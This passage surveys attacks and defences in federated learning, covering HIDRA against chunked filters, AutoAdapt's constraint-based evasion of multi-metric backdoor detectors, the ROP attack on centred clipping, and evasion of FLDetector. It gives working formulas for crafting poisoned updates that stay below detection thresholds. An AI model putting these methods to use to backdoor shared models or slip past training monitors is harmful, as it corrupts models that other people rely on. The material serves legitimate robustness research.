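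With only 100 clients, the chunks were probably unnecessary. The direction of greatest variance is always a combination of the updates, so a server can find it from the inner products between pairs of updates, which fit in a 100 × 100 table. For a model with 1.7 million parameters, filling the table takes about 17 billion multiplications. This takes seconds and is a tenth of the work needed just to form the chunks' covariance matrices. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods take on the order of n²d operations, but they still describe the bottleneck as fundamental.

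They argue for this with a reduction. They construct a class of inputs for which a fast strong rule would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance, and they know of no other fast way to find it. In these inputs, however, the honest mean is at the origin, so the plain average points towards the malicious vectors. The server can use that average to identify the malicious vectors and get the direction without a strong rule. The reduction is therefore no evidence that strong rules have to be slow. Zhu and colleagues had cited theoretical algorithms whose running time grows almost linearly with d. Choudhary and colleagues object that one of these needs a solver that does not exist for large d, and that another needs to know how many directions the attacker has corrupted.

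### How HIDRA stays under the threshold

HIDRA (short for "High Dimensional attack on Robust Aggregators") treats every chunk as a separate target. Let ḡ now be the honest mean within one chunk. All malicious clients send the same values for that chunk:

m = ḡ − a · ḡ/‖ḡ‖

This is the form that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used, with the inverse unit vector as the direction. The difference is that the attacker applies it chunk by chunk and does not have to search for the strength, because the threshold determines it. By the calculation above, the variance along the attacked direction becomes (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)a². Choudhary and colleagues use a slightly higher estimate, σ² + ε(1 − ε + ε²)a², and set it equal to ξ, which gives

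a = √((ξ − σ²) / (ε(1 − ε + ε²)))

The filter finds no direction with a variance above ξ, so it removes nothing. The average of the chunk moves by εa, which is of order √ε · σ and consistent with the proven bound. But the same shift is possible in every chunk. The combined shift across c chunks is √c times as long as the shift in one, and since c is d divided by a fixed chunk size, the total grows with √d.

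With σ = 1, ξ = √20 ≈ 4.47 and ε = 0.2, a is about 4.55. The greatest variance in each chunk is 0.8 + 0.16 · 4.55² ≈ 4.1, safely below the threshold, and the chunk's average moves by 0.2 · 4.55 ≈ 0.91. A million parameters make 1,000 chunks, so the average of the full vector moves by 0.91 · √1,000 ≈ 29. If the honest variance is also at most 1 over the full vector, a filter applied to all the parameters together would measure a variance of about 3,300 along the malicious direction.

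In this example, chunking makes the bias about 32 times as large. Choudhary and colleagues' theorem about HIDRA gives a bias of order √(εd), which suggests a factor of 1,000, but this bound omits the chunk size, which is assumed constant. Each chunk has a greatest variance, and these add up to at most V, so the argument about independent directions also applies and limits the factor to about 10 with 100 clients.

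The filter's theorem still holds, but it bounds the bias of a server that filters the whole vector, and this server filtered it in chunks. A weaker bound for the chunked version follows from adding up the chunks' squared errors. An operator who relies on a proof therefore has to compare the running code, including any shortcuts added for speed, with the algorithm in the theorem.

### Accuracy under HIDRA

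Choudhary and colleagues copied the set-up of Zhu and colleagues, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, similar data on every client, chunks of 1,000 and the same threshold. They trained small convolutional networks, with 320,000 parameters for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1.7 million for CIFAR-10. The table gives HIDRA's attack impact in points.

| Dataset | Filtering, attacker sees the honest updates | Filtering, attacker does not see them | No-Regret, attacker sees them |
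|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 86 | 87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | 26 | too slow to run |

In several of these tests, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 10%, no better than guessing. Earlier attacks reduced accuracy by less than 5% in the same set-up. Choudhary and colleagues also measured the bias directly in the tenth round and found that, as the number of parameters grew, it followed their formula almost exactly.

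Choudhary and colleagues call the loss of power relatively small when the attacker has to estimate the honest mean from its own 20 clients. That is fair for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the attack's impact fell by more than half. This attacker still knows the threshold, and the experiments don't include one who has to guess it.

HIDRA also works with fewer malicious clients. It lowered accuracy by 74 points on Fashion-MNIST with 5% of clients malicious, and by over 20 points on CIFAR-10 with 10%. The 74-point drop is slightly larger than the 70-point drop in the main test, so differences of a few points between settings probably mean little.

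These experiments do not separate the effect of the chunks from that of the threshold. The server used the same threshold for every chunk in every round, based on an upper estimate of 10⁻⁵ for the honest variance. In a chunk whose variance is only a tenth of that, HIDRA can shift the average by 2.9 standard deviations instead of 0.91. Choudhary and colleagues point out that a server could set a threshold for each chunk and that the attack would still apply, but they did not test this. They also did not run the filter on the whole vector for comparison. The conference's reviewers noted as a further limitation that all the tests used a single type of network.

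### The bound as a yardstick for the attack

A proven bound is useful to a tester even when the defence fails, because it shows how much stronger an attack could become. For ε = 0.2 and ξ = √20 · σ², the limit √(εξ / (1 − ε)) is about 1.06σ in each chunk. HIDRA reaches 0.91σ, or 86% of that limit. No attack that avoids triggering the filter can shift a chunk more than 16% further than HIDRA does. An attack that triggers the filter might do better by causing it to discard honest updates.

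The adaptive attack on FLTrust did no better than its starting point, but there was no known maximum shift to compare it with. If the attack had been known to reach 86% of the maximum, its failure would have been strong evidence for the defence.

The comparison depends on the constants, because Choudhary and colleagues prove that HIDRA's bias is of the same order as the upper bound, and two quantities of the same order can still differ by a factor of 100. The comparison also measures distance rather than lost accuracy, and the two CIFAR-10 results for Filtering show the difference. The threshold sets the size of the malicious shift, so the attacker who could not see the honest updates used a shift of the same size as the one who could. But it lacked an accurate centre and direction, and it did less than half the damage.

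### Faster filters

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena proposed no countermeasure, but Kolluri and Saxena worked on one soon afterwards. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues introduced RandEigen in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025). This filter needs neither chunks nor a threshold, and its running time is almost proportional to the size of the updates.

RandEigen first compresses each update to a much shorter vector by multiplying it with a random matrix. Every entry of the short vector mixes all the original parameters, so a shift spread over the whole model remains visible. For a network with 260,000 parameters, the short vector has about 1,250 entries. The server then looks for the direction of greatest variance among the short vectors and removes each update with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that direction. It stops when any of these conditions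 holds:

- The greatest variance has stopped changing from one pass to the next.
- The server has made 2εn passes.
- No more than (1 − 5ε)n updates remain.

At the end, it averages the original updates that survived.

Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen against HIDRA with 20% of clients malicious. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row is for a sentiment-analysis task with the language model BERT and 20 clients.

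| Task | RandEigen, no attack | RandEigen under HIDRA | Chunked Filtering under HIDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5 | 93.4 | 9.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 76.8 | 10.1 |
| Sentiment analysis | 92.5 | 92.7 | 43.7 |

RandEigen took about 2 seconds per round to aggregate updates on the image tasks, compared with almost 40 for the chunked filter. It also withstood the backdoor and other attacks that the older filters had handled.

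This is good evidence that RandEigen fixes the known weakness, but it is not an adaptive test. HIDRA targets a threshold and chunks, and RandEigen has neither. Lee and colleagues say that HIDRA "overfits" to the sharp thresholds of older filters. Their threat model allows an attacker who knows everything except the server's random numbers, yet none of their attacks was built for RandEigen.

One candidate attack would exploit the fact that each pass checks only one direction. Suppose the honest updates vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. With ε = 0.2, malicious updates can lie up to 2.2σ from the honest mean along the low-variance direction before it becomes the direction of greatest variance. Placing them at that distance would shift the average by 0.45σ. Later passes thin out the honest updates in the high-variance direction and may then reach the malicious ones, so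 an experiment would be needed to measure how much of the shift remains. Tripathi and colleagues found a related limit in SpectralKrum, which gave no advantage when malicious updates lay within the subspace that honest ones occupy.

RandEigen's proof does not fully cover the tested version either, because it assumes that at most one client in twelve is malicious, while the main tests used one in five. When the malicious fraction ε is one in five, (1 − 5ε)n is zero, so the condition meant to stop the server from discarding too many honest updates has no effect. That could matter, because with 100 clients and normally distributed updates, a single pass removes more than a quarter of the updates.

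The bound itself is loose. The theorem for the filter without compression limits the bias to

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ

which is about 188σ when 5% of clients are malicious. HIDRA's formula gives 0.43σ for a single chunk at that share. The bound also grows as the malicious share shrinks, although fewer attackers can only do less damage. It is independent of the number of parameters, as Lee and colleagues claim, but it is too large to serve as a yardstick for an attack. Other researchers have already adopted the rule. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses RandEigen as its state-of-the-art strong aggregator.

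A second filter also does without the threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) uses it for updates to which clients have added noise for privacy. The server needs to know only f, an upper limit on the number of malicious clients. The filter repeatedly lowers the weights of outliers until the total weight falls below n − 2f, then returns the weighted mean from the pass in which the largest variance in any direction was smallest. An attacker has no fixed value of ξ to aim for, but it can run the same filter on its own estimates and look for malicious updates that still have weight in the chosen pass.

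*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses random compression to speed up older rules such as Krum and Bulyan. The server computes the rule's weights from the compressed updates and applies them to the original updates. For 100 clients, the paper's theorem requires about 8,000 entries per compressed update if the compression is allowed to triple the bound on the squared error and to fail in 1% of cases. The error bound depends on the variance summed over all coordinates, so these rules remain weak.

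Zuo and colleagues suggest drawing a new random matrix in every round to resist adaptive attacks. This probably adds little protection, because the method works by keeping the distances between updates almost unchanged. A malicious update close enough to the others for Krum to select will usually stay close enough after compression, whichever matrix the server draws.

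## Evading several detection tests at once

RandEigen and the older filters check only the variance of the updates along one direction. Other defences measure several properties of each update, such as its length, its direction and its largest single change, and discard any update that looks unusual on one of them. An attacker then needs an update that carries a backdoor and passes every test.

Finding an update that evades several detection tests at once is a constrained optimisation problem, so a failed attack is good evidence for the defence only if the attacker had a good method of solving it. Papers on these defences often report a test against an "adaptive" attacker, but *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that the literature does not concretely define the term. In practice, it has usually meant an attacker who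 trains with one particular loss function from 2018.

### A fixed weight between attack and stealth

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced that loss as part of an attack on plain averaging. Their attacker trains a model with a backdoor, then scales up its update so that the server's average lands on that model. A server that inspects updates might notice this, so the attacker trains with

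Loss = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_stealth

L_attack measures the model's errors on a mixture of clean and backdoor examples. The attacker knows which detector the server uses, and L_stealth measures how unusual the model is by that detector's test. If the detector checks the cosine between each client's model and the global model, L_stealth is 1 minus that cosine. The attacker chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, before training.

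Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this "constrain-and-scale". Against the cosine detector, it gave higher backdoor accuracy (the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output) than training without the stealth term and then limiting the scaling. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which proposes the FedMAST defence, still includes it among six test attacks.

A small example shows where the method goes wrong. Suppose a detector measures a quantity x, and honest updates have values of x up to 1. The backdoor works best at x = 3, so L_attack is (x − 3)², and the attacker uses x² as L_stealth. The combined loss is lowest at

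x = 3α

The best choice is α = 1/3, which puts x exactly at the limit. With α = 0.4, x is 1.2 and the server discards the update. With α = 0.1, x is 0.3, so the update passes but the backdoor is much weaker than it could be.

Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, criticise the method because the attacker can find a good α only by trial, training a new model for each candidate. They also point out that the stealth term keeps penalising x after x has entered the normal range, because the loss doesn't specify where that range ends.

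To evade several detectors, the attacker adds several stealth terms to the attack loss, but the small ones have almost no influence. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, give the example of an attack loss of 10 and stealth terms of 1 and 0.0001. Training reduces the larger losses and leaves the smallest unchanged, even though the update may look very unusual to the server on that measure. Changing α does not help much, because it sets only the ratio of stealth to attack, (1 − α)/α, which is the same for every stealth term. This ratio runs from 9 at α = 0.1 to 0.11 at α = 0.9. Krauß and Dmitrienko therefore multiply each stealth term by a factor, fixed at the start, that brings it up to the size of the largest loss.

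### Ranges instead of weights

AutoAdapt, the method that Krauß and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed weight with explicit limits. In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. The malicious clients train clean models on their own data and compute every metric that the server uses. The smallest and largest values of a metric, m_min and m_max, form its normal range.
2. Each range becomes two constraints, m_min − m ≤ 0 and m − m_max ≤ 0, where m is the malicious model's value.
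3. The clients train on poisoned data for several epochs (passes through the data) without constraints.
4. They continue training with a loss that penalises violated constraints.
5. Each client submits the version of its model that violated the fewest constraints. If versions tie, it takes the one with the smallest total penalty.

The first step is familiar from earlier attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested it as a way to estimate a secret limit on the length of updates. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) takes a similar approach to robust aggregation rules by keeping malicious updates within the range that the rule accepts.

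The new part is the loss in the fourth step, which comes from a standard technique called the augmented Lagrangian. Write hⱼ for the left-hand side of constraint j, so that a positive hⱼ means a violation. Each constraint has its own multiplier λⱼ, which starts at zero, and all constraints share a constant ρ. The attacker minimises

L_attack + (1/2ρ) · Σ [max(0, λⱼ + ρhⱼ)² − λⱼ²]

and regularly updates each multiplier:

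λⱼ ← λⱼ + ρhⱼ if hⱼ ≥ 0, and λⱼ ← 0 if hⱼ < 0

In the example with one detector, the constraint is x − 1 ≤ 0. With ρ = 2, the first minimum is at x = 2, which violates the constraint by 1, so λ rises from 0 to 2. The next minimum is at x = 1.5, which raises λ to 3, and the one after that is at x = 1.25, which raises λ to 3.5. The values converge to x = 1 and λ = 4. The attacker reaches the limit without having to guess a weight, because the multiplier grows as long as the constraint is violated.

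The reset to zero is Krauß and colleagues' own change to the standard rule, which lowers a multiplier only gradually once its constraint holds. The gradual decrease causes trouble when two constraints form a range. Suppose the range is 0.4 to 0.5 and the metric started so far below it that λ, the multiplier for the lower limit, has grown to 3. With ρ = 10 and the metric now at 0.45, λ + ρh is still 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Without the reset, the penalty would keep pushing the metric up and might push it above 0.5.

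The reset can also discard a multiplier that is still needed. In the one-detector example, holding x at the limit requires λ = 4. If a noisy training step takes x to 0.99, the reset discards that λ, x drifts back over the limit, and λ has to grow again. Keeping the best version of the model partly makes up for this.

The problem of scale is smaller but remains. AutoAdapt sets ρ so that the penalty initially equals the attack loss, but caps ρ at 10. A violation of 0.0001 therefore adds at most 0.001 to the corresponding constraint's multiplier at each update.

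### Twenty-eight constraints

Krauß and colleagues tested AutoAdapt with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. All clients took part in every round, and their data came from the same distribution. They trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. The backdoor made the model label green cars as birds. Clients trained for ten epochs per round, and the malicious ones applied the constraints from the eighth epoch on.

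AutoAdapt needed four to seven batches of training data to bring the whole model's cosine distance within the honest range. Adding Euclidean distance raised this to 5 to 15 batches. In the hardest test, the server computed both distances separately for each of seven parts of the network, which the paper calls layers. With two limits on each distance, this made 28 constraints. After two to four epochs, AutoAdapt met 26 of them and narrowly missed the other two, with a total penalty of around 10⁻⁵.

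The fixed-weight method handled simple cases, but when it had to match every layer, it left at least one outside the honest range. A server that clustered the clients' values for that layer would have found the malicious models. Evaluators using the fixed-weight method would have concluded that the defence stopped an adaptive attacker, although a better search found updates that passed. Krauß and colleagues describe this baseline without the rescaling that Krauß and Dmitrienko had used, so the choice of baseline may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

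They also measured how long a malicious client needs for its ten epochs.

| Training method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| No stealth term | 10.87 |
| Fixed weight, one value of α | 25.46 |
| Fixed weight, nine values of α | 229.11 |
| AutoAdapt, constraints in the last three epochs | 20.50 |
| AutoAdapt, constraints in the last epoch only | 14.62 |

The paper's headline speed-up is 15-fold, from 229.11 seconds to 14.62, but one constrained epoch was not enough for the 28 constraints. With three epochs, the speed-up is 11-fold, and only 1.2-fold compared with a single fixed-weight run. Nearly all of the saving comes from not having to search for α.

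#### Attacks on complete defences

Krauß and colleagues then attacked a few complete defences. The first, which clustered updates by cosine distance, separated malicious from honest models when the attackers did not adapt. Under AutoAdapt, it removed only one honest model, and backdoor accuracy reached 100%. AutoAdapt also evaded FoolsGold, which looks for suspiciously similar updates in the last layer. Krum and Multi-Krum selected only malicious models, again with 100% backdoor accuracy.

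The Krum result is little evidence of how well the optimiser works, because Krum fails even against attackers who make no attempt at stealth. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's 2023 experiments, which also had nine malicious clients out of 20, such attackers reached 84% backdoor accuracy against Krum and 83% against Multi-Krum, compared with 43% under plain averaging.

The high share of malicious clients also made the attack easier because, with the backdoor in 45% of the updates, none of them needed to be very strong. An attacker with one client in 20 would have to plant a stronger backdoor in a single update or scale the update up, and either would make it harder to stay within the honest ranges. The nine clients also supplied nine clean models for estimating those ranges. When all clients' data come from the same distribution, the range of nine values covers 80% of honest values on average, while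 the range of two covers only a third. Krauß and colleagues say that two clean models are enough to define a range, but an attacker would find it harder to keep an update within such a narrow one.

AutoAdapt also needs a loss function for every metric, and training can use that loss only if small changes in the weights produce small changes in the metric. Krauß and colleagues acknowledge that such a loss can be very hard to construct.

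### Can conflicting metrics stop the attacker?

A few months before AutoAdapt appeared, Krauß and Dmitrienko designed a defence that relies on this difficulty. Their defence, MESAS (short for "Metric-Cascades"), uses six metrics, which the server computes for the whole model and for each layer.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| COS | Cosine distance between the client's model and the global model |
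| EUCL | Euclidean distance between the two models |
| COUNT | Number of weights that the client's training increased |
| VAR | Variance of the weights in the client's model |
| MIN | Smallest change in any weight, ignoring weights that did not change |
| MAX | Largest change in any weight |

For each metric, the server finds the median of the clients' values and checks whether the values above it are spread in the same way as those below. It uses three standard statistical tests, for equal means, equal variances and equal distributions, and looks for outliers beyond three standard deviations. If it finds a significant difference, it divides the values into two clusters and discards the updates in the smaller one. It repeats this until it finds no significant difference.

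The metrics are meant to conflict. Scaling an update to correct its EUCL value can change COS. An update with a normal COS value may have the wrong COUNT, and a few extreme weights that bring VAR back to normal will show up in MIN or MAX. Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that this puts the attacker in an "adversarial dilemma", forced to choose between a stealthy update that has too little effect and an effective one that gets caught.

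Across the six main scenarios, MESAS held backdoor accuracy to between 1.4% and 2.4%, compared with 43% to 84% under plain averaging. FLTrust, which had done well in other outside tests, let through a backdoor with 75% accuracy when the malicious clients kept their EUCL values within the range of honest clients.

The attackers who targeted MESAS used the fixed-weight loss with rescaled terms. They matched COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX, but then stood out in VAR and COUNT. In a few experiments they also matched VAR, but this greatly reduced normal accuracy. Matching COUNT as well was "impossible".

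#### Matching COUNT after training

COUNT depends only on the sign of each weight's change. Adjusting a weight slightly usually leaves that sign the same, so the gradient is zero and gives training no signal. This obstructs gradient-based search, but a solution may still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had broken some defences with the same weakness by replacing the step without a useful gradient with a smooth approximation. An attacker on MESAS could likewise replace the sign with a steep curve during training.

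The attacker could also correct COUNT after training, without any gradient. If the malicious model has 100,000 more increased weights than an honest one, the attacker can turn the 100,000 smallest increases into decreases of the same size. EUCL, MIN and MAX do not change, because they depend only on the size of each change. If the changes in the 11 million weights roughly follow a normal distribution, the correction moves the update by about 0.25% of its length, which is unlikely to disturb the backdoor. The same correction works layer by layer. Krauß and Dmitrienko include neither this correction nor a smooth approximation among the alternatives they discuss, so the failure of those alternatives to match COUNT is weak evidence for a dilemma.

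#### Matching the other metrics

The difficulty with VAR is better evidence of conflict between metrics, since VAR has a usable gradient and matching it reduced the model's accuracy. But the attackers still used fixed weights. Krauß and colleagues later found that when the fixed-weight method matched a metric, it caused larger side effects elsewhere than AutoAdapt did, including abnormal values for the smallest and largest weight changes. Some of the conflict therefore comes from the optimiser. Krauß and Dmitrienko concede that a better method for adapting to several metrics may exist.

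AutoAdapt's experiments cover only two of the six metrics and do not include MESAS, although Krauß and Dmitrienko worked on both, so they leave the question open. The published attack might well fail against MESAS because it tends to leave values at the edge of the honest range. Each value looks normal there on its own, but nine out of 20 at the same edge would distort the distribution, which MESAS tests for. Krauß and colleagues suggest giving each malicious client a slightly different range, which would spread the values out.

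A server cannot keep adding metrics either, because every extra test can discard honest updates. Krauß and Dmitrienko set the significance level at 0.0001 when clients had similar data and at 0.03 when their data differed most. At 0.03, the 18 comparisons for the whole model (six metrics with three tests each) would raise at least one false alarm in about 42% of rounds without an attack, if the tests were independent. The comparisons for each layer would add more false alarms. Krauß and Dmitrienko report only one or two honest updates wrongly removed in several experiments, but they acknowledge that the right significance level depends on the data and that new tasks may need a different one.

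### Removing the backdoors that pass

An attacker can always pass a filter by staying close enough to the honest updates. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, build a different dilemma on this fact. After filtering, their server trains the global model on a small clean dataset of its own, 2,000 examples in one setting. This erases weak backdoors. If δ is the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one, the filter stops attacks with δ above some limit δ₁, and the extra training removes those with δ below another limit δ₂. An attack can succeed only if

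δ₂ ≤ δ ≤ δ₁

and if δ₁ is smaller than δ₂, no such attack exists.

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences that used only one of these two mechanisms or combined them badly. Their attackers knew the defence and saw every honest update, and they broke all 13 using at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes only one. The same kind of attacker failed in every setting against three defences that combined extra training with a filter from FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics, another defence that measures updates in several ways. MESAS only filters, so by this argument it remains vulnerable.

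The argument has weak points. The claim that the two limits can overlap is a conjecture. The limits also depend only on distance, although the attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean showed that updates at similar distances can do very different amounts of damage. The server needs clean data, as it does for FLTrust. The researchers who proposed the combined defence also designed the attacks that failed against it.

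An attacker who can attack over many rounds also faces a less severe trade-off between stealth and effect. Most of the MESAS results come from a single attacked round, in which the backdoor has to take hold at once. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) describes MIGO, an attack that builds the backdoor gradually. It reached over 90% backdoor accuracy against a range of defences, and could succeed with only 0.1% of clients malicious, given enough rounds. Krauß and Dmitrienko also ran MESAS over 100 rounds, with good results, but none of their nine types of attack was designed to build up slowly. A detector that also uses each client's history is more likely to detect such an attack.

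## Attacks and defences that use past rounds

A robust rule can limit the attacker's influence in every round and still produce a useless model, because small errors add up over many rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* traces the success of the *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation attacks to this effect. If the aggregate is off by the same vector in each of 1,000 rounds, the total error is 1,000 times that vector. If the errors have the same length but random directions, the total is only about 32 times the length of one error, and if they alternate between a vector and its opposite, the total is zero.

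*Byzantines can also Learn from History* tests the last case on CIFAR-10, using the *A Little Is Enough* attack against a trimmed mean. That attack normally shifts the updates in almost the same direction every round (the cosine between consecutive shifts is 0.94), because the standard deviations of honest updates change slowly. When the malicious clients reversed the shift every other round, the model trained normally. Both versions of the attack are equally strong in any single round, so a one-round test can make a rule look safer or more fragile than it is.

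### What a server without memory cannot tell apart

Suppose the gradient at weight x is x, so the best weight is 0. Eight honest clients send x, and two malicious ones always send x − 1. Now suppose all ten clients are honest, but in every round two of them, by chance, draw unusual data and compute x − 1. The true gradient is then x − 0.2, and the best weight is 0.2. As in the lower bound for a single round, the server cannot tell the two cases apart. However many rounds it runs, it ends up at the same weight in both cases, which is at least 0.1 away from one of the two best weights.

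A server that records what each client sends can tell whether two clients are malicious or all are honest. If two are malicious, then after 100 rounds those two have deviated from x by −1 on average and the others by 0. If all are honest, each client has deviated by about −0.2 on average.

*Learning from History* proves a general version of this for rules whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' names in every round. On some bowl-shaped losses, such a rule keeps an error of at least the order of

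(f/n) · σ² / h

however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of an honest gradient, summed over all coordinates, and h is the curvature of the loss. Low curvature makes the error large because training pushes back only weakly against a steady bias.

The theorem covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. It also covers rules that store only their own past aggregates, such as SpectralKrum, because they do not track individual clients. If the attacker can control different clients in each round, the limit applies to every rule, with or without memory. The paper suggests registering participants in advance to prevent this.

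### Client momentum

The simplest way to use a client's history is to average it. Each honest client keeps a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β) · gᵢ,ₜ + β · mᵢ,ₜ₋₁

With β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last ten rounds, and with β = 0.99 the last hundred. The noise in different rounds is independent and partly cancels, so the variance of what honest clients send falls by a factor of

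(1 − β) / (1 + β)

The paper gives the factor as 1 − β, which is the same to within a factor of two. The standard deviation falls to 23% of its old value at β = 0.9 and to 7% at β = 0.99. An attacker who could once hide a shift of one standard deviation can now hide only 0.23 or 0.07 of that. A malicious client that keeps the old shift stands out, because averaging does not reduce a steady bias.

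Momentum only helps when clients take part repeatedly, because a phone that takes part once has no earlier gradients to average. Like larger batches, momentum does not reduce permanent differences between clients' data. The average also includes gradients from older versions of the model, so steps should be small when β is high.

With a suitable robust rule, the error now vanishes in the long run. The average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is at most of the order of

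√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n) )

so four times as many rounds halve the bound.

### Centred clipping

The same paper proposes a rule to go with momentum. Centred clipping measures every client's vector from a reference point v, normally the previous round's aggregate, and shortens any difference longer than a radius τ:

F = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

The running example has eight honest values from 0.8 to 1.2 and two malicious values of 100. If the previous aggregate was 0.9 and τ is 0.5, the rule cuts both malicious differences to 0.5 and returns 1.08. No client can move the result by more than τ/n, which is 0.05 here.

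Clipping lets every client keep some influence, which matters even without an attack. In one test on MNIST, each digit was half as common as the one before, and 16 honest clients computed each gradient from a single image. The median and Krum treated gradients from rare digits as outliers, so models trained with them learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the data. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

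In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all cases, often performing nearly as well as training without an attack. The evidence has two gaps. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious clients, while the tests used 20%, or 44% for inner product manipulation. All four attacks tested were also older than the defence.

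### An attack through the reference point

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* supplied the missing adaptive attack. It starts from the fact that the server clips around the previous aggregate, while older attacks add their shift to the current honest mean.

Suppose τ = 1 and positions are measured from the reference point. The honest mean lies 3 units north, and the attacker wants to push the model east. An attack that starts from the honest mean and adds 1 unit east sits at (1, 3). Its distance from the reference is 3.16, so the server shortens it to (0.32, 0.95), which pushes the model mostly north, towards the honest mean. An attacker who starts from the reference instead sends (1, 0), which the server does not shorten, so the whole vector pushes the model east.

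Malicious clients can work out the reference from two successive models, so it only remains to choose a direction. Centred clipping checks only the distance from v and ignores the angle, so any direction passes. The paper picks one perpendicular to the reference. The attacker takes a vector of all ones, removes the part that lies along the reference, and scales the rest to length z. Every malicious client then sends

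m = v + z · p/‖p‖

where p is the perpendicular part. (By default, p is perpendicular to a mixture of 90% previous aggregate and 10% current honest mean.) The vector of ones never changes and the reference changes slowly, so p points almost the same way every round and the shifts accumulate. Momentum even helps the attacker here, because it makes the reference steadier. The paper calls the attack "relocated orthogonal perturbation", or ROP.

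Each successful round also corrupts the next reference. Under attack with β = 0.99 and τ = 1, the malicious vectors had an average cosine of 0.27 with the reference, while the honest mean had a cosine of 0.04. A server that looked for outliers by this angle would have flagged the honest clients.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, with similar data on all clients and 5 of 25 clients malicious. Centred clipping uses τ = 1.

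| Rule | β | *A Little Is Enough* | Inner product manipulation | ROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | 0 | 36.9 | 68.3 | 22.8 |
| Centred clipping | 0.9 | 80.1 | 86.3 | 46.2 |
| Centred clipping | 0.99 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 48.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 49.6 | 85.0 | 60.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | 71.8 | 85.4 | 61.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.99 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 65.9 |

Centred clipping with strong momentum looks almost perfect against the two older attacks, but under ROP it does worse than the trimmed mean, a much older rule. With heterogeneous data and β = 0.99, ROP reduced accuracy to 26.4% for centred clipping and 49.3% for the trimmed mean.

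The comparison with *A Little Is Enough* somewhat overstates ROP's advantage, because the usual formula gives that attack only about a quarter of its original strength on CIFAR-10. The paper's tests of ROP's own settings are better evidence for the geometric argument. At β = 0.9, centred clipping reached 63.6% accuracy when the perpendicular shift was added to the honest mean, 57.8% when it was added halfway between the honest mean and the reference, and 46.2% when it was added to the reference itself. So the direction causes a good part of the damage, and moving the attack from the honest mean to the reference lowers accuracy by another 17 points.

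Letting the attacker see the honest updates made little difference. When the attacker used only the previous aggregate, accuracy was 40.1% at β = 0.9 and 57.0% at β = 0.99, compared with 46.2% and 49.3% for the default attack. The number of malicious clients mattered more. When clients used momentum and had similar data, accuracy was about 85% with one malicious client out of 25, and with three it fell to 72% at β = 0.9 and 66% at β = 0.99.

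The paper's remedy is to make the reference harder to predict. The server sorts clients by their angle to the reference, divides them into clusters, and forms small groups with one random client from each cluster. It averages the first group, clips the average around the old reference, uses the clipped average as the reference for the next group, and so on. With β = 0.9, this brought accuracy close to its level without an attack.

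But ROP targets a single fixed reference, so it is not an adaptive attack on the new rule. The paper describes a weakness that an adaptive attack could use. The groups keep identical malicious clients apart only if those clients all fall into one cluster. Malicious clients that send vectors at different angles would land in several clusters, and some groups would contain two or three of them.

### Predicting each client's next update

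FLDetector uses history to catch malicious clients. Its premise is that an honest client's updates all come from the same data, so its next update should follow from its last one. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, in *Decoding FL Defenses*, describe how the server makes the prediction:

ĝᵢ,ₜ = gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + H · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

H is an estimate of the loss's curvature, which determines how much the gradient changes when the weights change. If a client last sent 1.0, the curvature is 2 and the weight has since moved by −0.1, the server predicts an update of 1.0 + 2 × (−0.1) = 0.8. For a large model, H is far too large to store, so the server uses L-BFGS, a standard method that computes the product of H and the weight change directly from recent changes in the model and in the updates.

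A client's suspicion score is the distance between its actual and predicted updates. The server collects the scores from the last N rounds and checks whether the clients fall into more than one group. If they do, it treats the group with the higher average score as malicious, removes it and restarts training.

Honest clients' updates also differ from their predicted values, since every gradient is noisy. Khan and colleagues exploited this with an adaptive attack in which malicious clients add a perturbation about as large as the normal prediction error. On FEMNIST, FLDetector missed every malicious client. On CIFAR-10 the results were mixed. The paper's results table has two cases in which FLDetector caught every malicious client, although the paper's text mentions only one.

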